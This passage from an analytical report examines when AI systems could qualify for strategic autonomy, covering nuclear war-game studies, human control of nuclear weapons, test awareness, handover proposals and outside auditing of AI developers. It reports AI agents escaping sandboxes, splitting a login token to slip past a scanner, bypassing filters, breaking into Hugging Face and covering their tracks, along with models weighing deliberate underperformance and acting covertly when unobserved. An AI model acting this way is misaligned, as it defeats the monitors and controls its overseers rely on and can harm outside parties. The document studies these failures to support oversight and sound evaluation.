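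Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model ever chose to give in or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline, so an examiner who had run only the open-ended games would have qualified it as cautious.

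These rates are doubtful predictors of what a model would do in a real crisis. The designers choose the scenario and the list of possible actions, and offering many levels of nuclear escalation encourages players to use them. Models are also trained on a great deal of fiction and strategic theory in which crises escalate, and may respond to the exercise as a story with no real deaths. People also behave differently in games for that reason. A government would probably give a model different instructions and have staff question its advice.

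A model that escalates in a war game might show restraint in reality, but the results are still useful because they can reveal instability. A change of deadline or instructions should not make a cautious strategist reckless without good reason, and a body considering a system for command can disqualify one that changes in this way. Good conduct would be much weaker grounds for giving a system command, whether in 21 games or 2,100, because a model that shows restraint in a game might have recognised the test.

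### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear use is the clearest case in which governments withhold authority from AI systems however well they score. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

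Congress wrote a similar principle into law in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year. Section 1638 is a statement of policy, with no penalty attached, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. Guidance under Biden's national security memorandum on AI had also forbidden agencies to remove people from these decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded both the memorandum and the guidance, and its public text does not mention nuclear weapons. It could not repeal Section 1638, however, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum.

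The case for the exclusion rests partly on how rare a real attack is. Suppose an automatic system checks for an attack every minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, which would be an excellent error rate for most machines. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. If a real attack came once in a thousand years, the system would respond to more than 500 false alarms for every real attack. Nobody could confirm a low enough error rate by testing. There is also no human record to compare the system with, because no leader has ever had to respond to a nuclear attack.

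In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles than the handful on his screen, and correctly reported a malfunction. An automatic system relying on the same satellites would have had no basis for rejecting the warning unless its designers had anticipated his reasoning.

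Lowther and McGiffin made the opposing case in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders, and suggested an automated response as one way to keep deterrence credible. Human error strengthens their argument. In 1979, American warning staff saw false signs of a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Petrov's good judgement may have been luck, and another officer on the same shift might have passed the warning on.

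This is a real objection to relying on frightened people with a few minutes to think. But automation would leave the faulty satellite and the misplaced training scenario in place while removing the person who might notice them. A safer answer is to keep enough weapons where they would survive an attack, for instance on submarines, so that nobody has to decide in minutes. AI systems could still help by checking warnings for errors, though a president who saw only what an AI system had selected would be in much the same position as the general with three bad plans.

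### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The United States has no such exclusion for other weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic, one of its suppliers, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose and insisted on keeping exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the best AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable.

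The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use Claude in these ways, but that the law and the chain of command, not a company, should set the limits on military operations. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defence work, and Anthropic went to court.

Anthropic knew the model better, having trained it and studied its failures, while the Pentagon knew more about the missions, the enemy and the safeguards around the weapon. Commanders also answer for the result, which is a strong reason to give them the final decision. But the Pentagon was in a hurry, which made it a poor judge of the model's faults, and Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate those faults when it warned against using its own product.

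Neither side stated publicly what error rate would be low enough. If they had agreed on a threshold for a particular weapon and mission, they could have tested Claude against it and settled whether it was ready. They would still have disagreed about who was entitled to set the threshold.

NSPM-11 adopted the government's position. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, subject to temporary waivers. According to Fudan University, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis links the supplier clause directly to the dispute with Anthropic.

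The clause removes a possible safeguard, since a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can no longer switch the model off on its own authority. But it also prevents a company from withdrawing a system in the middle of a battle, a risk that would make the system unreliable however well it scored. The ban on unapproved changes helps testers too, because an update by the supplier could mean that the weapon in the field was no longer the one the three officials reviewed.

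## Proposals for handing strategic decisions to AI systems

Some AI safety researchers expect that developers will eventually let AI systems manage AI development. The systems would do the research, build their own successors, respond to threats from rival projects, and decide when to move on to more capable systems. This is much closer to full strategic autonomy than running a shop or a reservoir. The proposals mostly require the systems to be at least as good as the people they would replace, and the few numbers in them are guesses.

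### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People hand over trust when they give an AI system enough power that it could seriously harm them and they couldn't stop it. They hand over decisions when the system makes the choices in practice, even if a person still formally approves them. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay, illustrates the difference with programming. A programmer who lets a coding agent write most of a program, and couldn't find a security hole if the agent planted one, has handed over trust. If the programmer also accepts whatever design the agent suggests, they have handed over decisions.

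Formal authority does not reliably show who is making the decisions. If a child king leaves the kingdom to his vizier, the king's word is still law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war.

A city could hand over trust to its water agent while handing over few decisions, or the reverse. If the agent controlled every gate but followed the engineers' plan, the city would have handed over trust, because the agent could empty the reservoirs before anyone reached a valve. The city would instead have handed over decisions if the council adopted every plan the agent proposed but the engineers kept control of the gates.

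Before handing over trust, the city needs to know that the agent won't abuse its power. To hand over decisions, it also needs to know that the agent has good judgement and would weigh farms against households as the city would. *Types of Handoff to AIs* compares the decision to a charity choosing a chief executive. A candidate might never lie to the board or resist dismissal, but still take risks the board would hate.

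A reader of the draft objected that there is no clear boundary at which trust has been handed over. A company's employees could destroy it by acting together, but nobody would say that the shareholders had made a momentous decision to trust them. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight remains, and whether power lies with one system or with several competing ones. Those questions are better for an examiner, who can list the system's possible actions and find out who could stop each one and how fast. Asking whether trust has been handed over is still useful for challenging a plan that promises to keep a human in the loop but gives the system enough power to ignore that human.

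### When handover might be safer than human oversight

The argument for handover starts from the weaknesses of human oversight. Human overseers leak secrets, make mistakes and stop paying attention after too many false alarms. They may also be unable to keep up with the volume of work. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, the developer needs 500 full-time reviewers. If it has too few, they will approve most of the work without properly checking it.

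Replacing the overseers with AI agents would therefore improve safety if the agents were more capable than the people they replace at everything the job involves, and also more trustworthy. Being trustworthy means that they are about as safe as they appear in tests and will remain so until the job is finished. Both conditions are defined relative to the human overseers, without a numerical threshold.

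How hard the thresholds are to meet depends on the job. A developer could ask a system to do everything needed to produce safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, or only to produce a somewhat more capable successor that is fit to take over in turn. The developer could also use the system as an adviser on whether to hand over strategic decisions at all. Even the adviser's job is risky, because an untrustworthy system would recommend itself, and an honest one could be mistaken about what the work will involve.

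A developer could test the agents' capability much as employers assess job candidates, by having experts question them at length and staff work beside them for months. To test how the agents handle long projects, the developer could remove AI safety research from 2024 onwards from a model's training data and see whether the model reaches the same results. Such tests are expensive, so developers would probably run too few to establish reliability. Rediscovering a known result also tests research ability more than strategy.

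Trustworthiness is harder to establish. Good behaviour in tests is evidence of good behaviour on the job if the tests resemble the job and the system isn't faking. But no test is as long as the job, which may amount to decades of human work. One answer is to proceed by induction, where the developer tests the agents well enough to trust them with the first stretch of work, and during that stretch they check one another and prepare harder tests for the next. If the agents preserve their good behaviour at every stage at least as well as human overseers would have, handover never becomes a worse choice than keeping humans in charge.

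The induction fails if small errors accumulate. If each stage has a 2 per cent chance of going wrong unnoticed, the chance of at least one such error over ten stages is about 18 per cent. Supporters reply that agents may correct small errors as they go, but nobody has shown that AI systems do this. The induction also requires the agents to fail independently. If they are all copies of one model, a bad argument that persuades one of them may persuade them all, whereas some human overseers would probably have objected.

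A developer could also look for the point at which more human research would no longer change the decision. Agents would first do the equivalent of years of supervised research on whether to hand over strategic decisions, and keep full records. People would then sample the records to check whether the agents had considered particular objections or run particular experiments. If they always had, further human work would add little. But reviewers would find only the omissions they thought to check for.

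A more basic weakness of comparing AI systems with human overseers is that a dangerous system can pass. If human oversight has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and handover has a 30 per cent chance, handover is safer but still a terrible risk. The standard also falls as oversight gets worse, so a developer that hires too few reviewers could justify handing decisions to a system that a more careful developer would reject.

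### Capabilities, alignment and hard-to-check questions

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers a developer that has to hand decisions to AI systems quickly, perhaps within months. It recommends choosing systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. A scheming system behaves well to gain power it would later use for its own ends.

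The systems would need good judgement on questions where feedback is poor or absent, such as when to advance AI capabilities and when to hold back. They would have to accept correction and shutdown through official channels, and keep trying to do what people want on tasks that nobody can check. They would have to keep all these qualities while thousands of copies or more worked at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. They need not be perfect at the start if they are good enough to make their successors wiser and better aligned.

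| What the developer needs to know | Standard | Type of standard |
|---|---|---|
| Are the systems capable enough? | Research ability and judgement that compete with top human experts | Comparison |
| Are they aligned enough? | As acceptable as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers doing the work | Comparison |
| Will they manage the risks, given a good start and about a month's lead over rivals? | Above 90% | Guess, with a question mark in the original |
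| What counts as fairly high assurance? | 95% | Example |
| How long should a trial run be? | A fifth of the time the systems would have after handover | Suggestion |

Even if the 90 per cent figure is right, the chance of failure could be nearly one in ten, and there might be no second attempt. The comparison with experts is also vague. Redwood Research names four prominent figures in AI safety who disagree a great deal, and thinks that judgement as good as theirs would be enough. It argues that the systems could do so much work that evidence would settle many disputes, and mistakes would mostly cause delays. That is plausible for research questions, but less reassuring for a decision such as whether to build a more capable successor this month, where two experts may give opposite answers and a mistake could be irreversible.

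No examiner has an answer key for questions like that, and the examiner may understand less than the system does. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* repeats an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child, and some want the money. The child has to design an interview or work trial to tell them apart.

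Redwood Research suggests finding questions that are equally hard but easier to mark. An examiner could give a system only the string theory papers published before some early date and see whether it makes sensible progress. Two organisations that study AI risk, MIRI and CLR, have unpublished research that an examiner could use in the same way, since it is unlikely to be in a model's training data. Forecasting is another option if the developer has never trained the system to forecast, because it would show whether the system applies its full abilities to an unfamiliar task.

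A more ambitious idea is to measure how much a system's behaviour depends on the quality of its supervision during training. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a system, with reviewers who spend one, ten and a hundred hours on each task, then has a much more thorough panel score all three. Scores of 60, 80 and 81 would suggest that better supervision had stopped mattering, so the system might also do well on tasks that nobody can supervise. Scores of 60, 70 and 80 would suggest that the system had learned to satisfy its reviewers and would do worse where they couldn't follow its work.

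The last test is a trial run, which would last one month if the systems would have five months after handover. The developer would then have to extrapolate only from one month to five. At 50 times human speed, each copy would do about four years of work during the trial. People could need many months or years to check that much conceptual work, because in philosophy or strategy checking an answer is often about as hard as producing it. If the human markers share a mistaken view, the system that imitates it will get the best score.

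Redwood Research does not expect the tests to give high assurance, and it has no method for estimating the overall chance that handover would succeed. It assumes that the developer has separately ruled out scheming and made sure that the systems don't behave differently because they know they are being tested. It thinks that ruling out scheming is most of the difficulty in reaching 95 per cent assurance, so the tests address the smaller part of the problem.

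If the tests cannot establish that a system makes good strategic decisions, people could keep making those decisions while the system did the rest, but only for a limited time, because the system would work much faster than they could decide. The proposal is ultimately to hand over strategic decisions when doing so looks better than the alternatives. A developer with almost no time left might therefore hand them over to systems it believed were probably scheming. Such a rule can help a developer choose between disastrous options, but a body that qualifies systems needs a standard that doesn't drop when time runs short.

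### A model of delegation under suspicion

A designer who cannot tell whether a system is aligned can still limit the possible gains and losses from delegating to it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses this choice mathematically. In its model, a designer must decide which patients should receive a treatment that helps some and harms others. Each patient helped counts as +1, each harmed as −1, and each left untreated as 0. An AI system can use extra data to tell patients apart, but the designer does not know whether it is trying to help or harm as many as possible.

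Suppose 180 patients look alike to the designer, and the treatment would help 80 and harm 100. Without the AI system, the best choice is to treat nobody. The designer can limit the system by fixing the number of patients it treats and by restricting its data. In the third row below, the data never single out a group in which fewer than a third would benefit.

| What the designer does | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
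|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes the number treated | 80 | +80 | −80 | −20 |
| Fixes the number and restricts the data | 30 | +30 | −10 | +5 |

With unrestricted data, an aligned system picks the 80 patients who would benefit and a misaligned one picks 80 who would not. With restricted data, even a misaligned system has to include ten patients who benefit among the 30 it treats. The weighted score is calculated for a cautious designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. This designer should delegate only with the restricted data. Delegating with unrestricted data is better than treating nobody only if the worst case has less than half the weight, while with restricted data the limit is three quarters.

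Limiting the number of patients is therefore not enough. If the data are unrestricted, each point the designer adds to the best-case result lowers the worst-case result by a point. Restricting the data improves this trade-off only if the designer restricts the right data. Where treatment usually fails, the system should be free to learn who would clearly benefit, but the designer may need to limit how well it can identify those who would clearly be harmed. Where treatment usually works, the designer may need to limit how well the system can identify those who would clearly benefit, while leaving it free to learn who would clearly be harmed.

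Fudenberg and Liang also find that a designer should delegate close calls first. In their example, treatment helps 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients in three age groups. As the designer becomes more cautious, it withdraws the 1/10 group from the system first and the 4/9 group last. In the 1/10 group, no restriction on the data can guarantee that more than a tenth of the patients the system treats will benefit, while in the 4/9 group the guarantee can be almost half.

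Fixing the number of treatments is like capping how many contracts the water agent may sign. Restricting its data might mean withholding which villages have no backup well, so that a hostile agent couldn't target them. But a well-meaning agent needs that information to protect those villages. The model makes this tradeoff explicit, which is useful even when nobody can quantify it.

The model also relies on conditions that a strategic examiner rarely has. It assumes that the designer knows how often treatment works in each group, but no city knows what share of ten-year contracts turn out well. It also assumes that the system is either perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile, and that there is only one round of decisions, so the designer can't learn from the system's conduct. An extension lets harm count for more than benefit. If harm counts nine times as much, treatment is worthwhile only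 for patients with at least a 90 per cent chance of benefiting, which is the cost rule in another form. But the weight on the worst case reflects how cautious the designer is and can't be calculated.

### Systems that recognise a test

A pass mark relies on the system behaving on the job as it did in the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the evidence from testing depends on this assumption. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a coding system is misaligned. If a misaligned system planted a security flaw in 1 per cent of all tasks, including tests, it would almost certainly plant at least one in 1,000 tests. After 1,000 tests without a flaw, the odds that the system is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

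If the system can tell tests from real work, a misaligned one will plant flaws only in real work and pass every test. The odds therefore stay at 50:50 after 1,000 tests or a million. The city's 299 error-free test releases would be equally uninformative if its agent could tell them from real releases.

Testing works better if the system can't tell tests from real tasks. In the simplest version of the model, a misaligned system that maximises damage would plant a flaw in about one task in 1,000. It would then have a 37 per cent chance of passing, and would plant about ten flaws in 10,000 real tasks. Since an aligned system always passes, a system that passed would have about a 27 per cent chance of being misaligned. That is far worse than 1 in 20,000, but the tests catch most misaligned systems and keep the rest from planting flaws more often.

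A system that can only sometimes tell real work from tests can undermine testing almost as much as one that always can. If real work sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, a misaligned system can behave well until it sees one, and extra tests would not expose it. A system doesn't need a mind to behave differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, recognised emissions tests and ran cleanly during them because engineers had programmed them to.

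AI models can recognise many tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers in biology because a high score would prevent its deployment. It concluded that this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured the ability more systematically by giving models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

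Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Also in 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. All these models are from 2025, and an examiner should assume that newer ones are at least as good at recognising tests.

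Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work, or by limiting a system to jobs that resemble its tests. They can also look inside the model. In its 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test and found that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Researchers can use such an experiment to estimate how much of a good score is due to recognition, assuming they have suppressed the right activity. Kovařík and colleagues caution that an advanced system might also learn to mislead researchers who inspect its internals, but they consider it far from proven that testing must eventually fail.

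Realistic tests are easiest to build for routine work. A simulated request to fix a program can look just like a real one, but a system that suddenly receives authority over a city's water supply, or over the next generation of AI, has good evidence that it is being tested.

### Conduct without power

An AI system that never fakes its behavior may still change when it gains power. Shakespeare's King Lear gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and learns what they think of him only after he has given everything away. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* applies the story to AI systems that behave well while people can correct them. No examiner can directly test what these systems would do once people can no longer correct them, because the examiner still has power over the system in any test the examiner can stop.

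A trial run gives limited evidence of how an AI agent would act once people could no longer take back control. An agent that manages one reservoir well for a year does so while engineers can still take the reservoir back. Its record would look the same whether it was planning to misuse its power later or had no such plan but had never faced the temptation.

If researchers could establish that a system was honest, they could ask it whether it or another system would take control given the chance. An honest system could still be wrong about what it would do, as people often are about how they would behave in office. Researchers could also simulate opportunities to seize power and train the system not to take them, but the system might recognise the simulation.

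The most practical proposal is to increase the system's power in small steps that people can reverse. The system's conduct at one step is reasonable evidence of how it will behave at the next. No such evidence exists for a step that people can't reverse, so a body that wants to keep its authority should stop before taking one. A developer that hands over trust completely takes such a step. It may have good reasons, but it hasn't qualified the system, because it can no longer withdraw its permission.

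### The case against any qualifying score

Some researchers conclude that no score should qualify an AI system for full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as users cede more control to an AI agent. Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025). They use "fully autonomous" for AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight, which they consider crucial for reducing the risks.

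This is an argument from risk, and evidence could in principle answer it. Even if more autonomy always brings more risk, some autonomy may be worth having, as with a driverless car, which is riskier than a parked car but safer than one with a drunk driver. The argument is much stronger for strategic decisions, because the losses may be irreversible and evidence that could justify the risk is very hard to get. It supports refusing to qualify any system that examiners can't yet test adequately, which currently includes every candidate for strategic autonomy, but it can't show that adequate testing will always be impossible.

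The argument from legitimacy would apply even to an AI system that never made a mistake. Deciding whether farms or households should get less water in a dry year is partly a choice about whose interests matter more. The people affected have a claim to make that choice themselves, or through someone they can question and vote out. A perfect forecasting record would not entitle an AI system to make it, just as it would not entitle a hydrologist. Redwood Research accepts part of this argument, since it wants people to keep control of questions such as how the world should be governed in the long run. But it also expects AI systems to face value-laden questions along the way, such as how far they may go in lobbying a government.

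Consent might address the argument from legitimacy, which no test result can do. A city could vote to let an agent set its water priorities for two years, publish the agent's reasons and keep the right to dismiss it. The vote would give the agent a mandate but would not make it competent, so the city would still need the evidence about risk. AI development is a harder case, because the consequences would fall on people everywhere and a company's board can consent only for the company.

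Refusing handover has risks too. People might manage AI development badly, or too slowly to deal with a rival's dangerous system. Redwood Research expects that human oversight of sufficiently capable systems will stop working in any case, so refusing to hand over would leave people with only nominal control. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that powerful actors will probably hand over trust too early, so that AI systems could take over if they tried, and hand over decisions too late, so that slow human committees still decide matters the systems would handle better.

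The argument that the alternatives to handover are worse is a good reply to anyone who thinks that keeping people in charge is automatically safe. But it depends on the alternatives being as bad as its supporters say, and developers have some influence over that. A company that races its rivals and then hands decisions to AI systems because it has run out of time has helped to cause that shortage of time. Redwood Research says that gaining more time would be much better than handing over in a rush. It also warns that a reckless company might ignore its own systems' advice to slow down, which would make handover less valuable.

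## Who sets the thresholds and who audits them

AI developers already let agents work for long periods inside their own companies, and they mostly decide for themselves when that is safe. The same company chooses the tests, runs them, judges the results and benefits if the agent passes. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026 without a public numerical threshold.

### OpenAI withdraws a model and brings it back

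OpenAI gave limited internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, while the benchmark's instructions said to post them on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results publicly. In another case, a scanner stopped it from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed.

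OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breach over the next several weeks.

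OpenAI published the kinds of evidence it used, but not how many situations it replayed, what share of bad actions the safeguards caught, or what share would have been enough. The number of replays matters because even if the safeguards had caught every bad action in 20 independent replays, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on their miss rate would still be 14 per cent. The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

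When the monitor interrupts a session, the user can review it and let the model continue. The user knows best what they asked for, but they also want the work finished. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi credits the company for pausing and publishing the details, but objects that the underlying fault remains if the model still tries to get around its restrictions.

OpenAI began a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever these involved tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Soon afterwards, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved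 the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI may have defined "confident" and "reliably" numerically for internal use, but no figures seem to be public. A model that exceeds its scope in one task in a thousand would seem reliable to a programmer who runs ten tasks a week, but in a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day, it would exceed its scope ten times a day.

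OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 models, so at least some of the paused work has presumably resumed, though it is unclear which safeguards the company considered sufficient. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the behaviours it tests for in those models, including agents bypassing explicit refusals, exceeding their permissions or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. A threshold would also have to specify how many failures are acceptable.

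OpenAI now writes safety cases as well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces these structured arguments to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop, which includes training, and to release. The September incident supports that view. The agent got past the filter during training, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late.

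A safety case for a training run is about a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to rely on how the previous model behaved and how well the sandbox held, and assume that the new model won't be much better at escaping. That assumption failed with OpenAI's long-running model. Someone also has to judge the safety case. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, in 2025 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind also used internal councils, and Anthropic sent high-risk cases to its board and to a trust that helps govern the company.

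### Anthropic changes its commitment

A developer that sets its own threshold can also remove it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how the earliest policies set conditions for halting development if a developer's safeguards could not manage the risks. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

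A serious argument for this change is that if Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, the most capable models would come from companies that might be less careful. But rivals are usually close behind, so a promise to stop only with a large lead may never apply. It also makes the decision depend on competitors' progress, which no safety test measures. Anthropic could pause one model and continue with another that had identical test results, because a competitor had caught up in the meantime.

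thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei answered critics by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are much weaker evidence of what test result would make it do so again.

Even when a threshold stays in place, people can disagree about whether a system has reached it. Anthropic's policy has a danger threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

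METR then examined the question with much deeper access. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold, though she did not present this as METR's official finding.

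That range is wide enough that if a policy put the threshold at a doubling, Anthropic could be on either side of it. A cautious examiner would act on the highest value, 3, while a company that used the middle or bottom of the range could give itself several more months. Outsiders can't easily determine where in the range Anthropic falls, because the public version of METR's report omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

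### Knowledge, speed and the Boeing 737 MAX

Developers have two advantages as judges of their own systems. They know far more than anyone else about how they trained a model and where it has failed, and they can act within hours. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model without needing a regulator's permission. The people and equipment for an outside check are also scarce. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is privately owned, and most researchers who can evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them.

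American aviation regulators relied on the same argument for decades. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf. Its acting head told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. Certification rules do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, but Boeing had classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a less serious category. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In Boeing's own simulator, one test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. In its 2020 final report on the aircraft, the House transportation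 committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test result.

Boeing chose the severity category, which determined which limit applied and how much evidence Boeing needed. It did not falsify a failure rate or lower the one-in-a-billion limit. An AI developer makes the same kind of choice as Boeing when it rates an agent's bad actions as low severity.

Boeing still paid the employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee cited, 39 per cent of respondents reported possible undue pressure. Such pressure can shift a judgement about pilots' reactions even if nobody lies.

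Airliners became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. The FAA's managers also made mistakes, and in some cases overruled their technical staff. When Congress reformed the system in 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf and banned companies from interfering with them. The case against self-certification is stronger for AI, because AI developers have largely written their own rules, while Boeing had to apply rules written by others to an aircraft with well-understood physics.

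### What METR asks to see

In October, METR published *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a proposal for outside assessment that divides the subject into alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. For alignment, assessors would analyse incidents inside the company and examine whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. For control, they would ask whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught.

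A developer that finds an agent cheating will usually train it to stop. This training may end the cheating, or it may only suppress it, so that the agent cheats only where the developer can't see it. Tests of the finished model may give the same result in both cases, so an assessor has to look at how the model changed.

In July, METR had already set out how to investigate incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions: which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and what in their training produced the behaviour. To answer the last question, investigators need to run the models themselves and study the training data.

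METR says outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That includes training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated, with six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the agents doing the analysis was often wrong or overconfident.

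Outside reviewers have found faults that developers missed, even in short checks. METR reports that in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had relied on a safeguard of this kind when it restored access to its long-running model. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several new vulnerabilities.

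METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a wider exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks. Without the number of tasks the agents attempted, that count can't be converted into an error rate, so it could justify restricting a system but not qualifying one for autonomy.

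Outsiders can also check how a company applied its own threshold. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR the internal evidence behind its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 was below the company's autonomy threshold. Such a review can reveal a wrong conclusion, but the company still chooses the threshold.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators a continuing place inside AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would also give them "employee-like access".

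Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what METR publishes and can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels get much less access and need its permission to publish.

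OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
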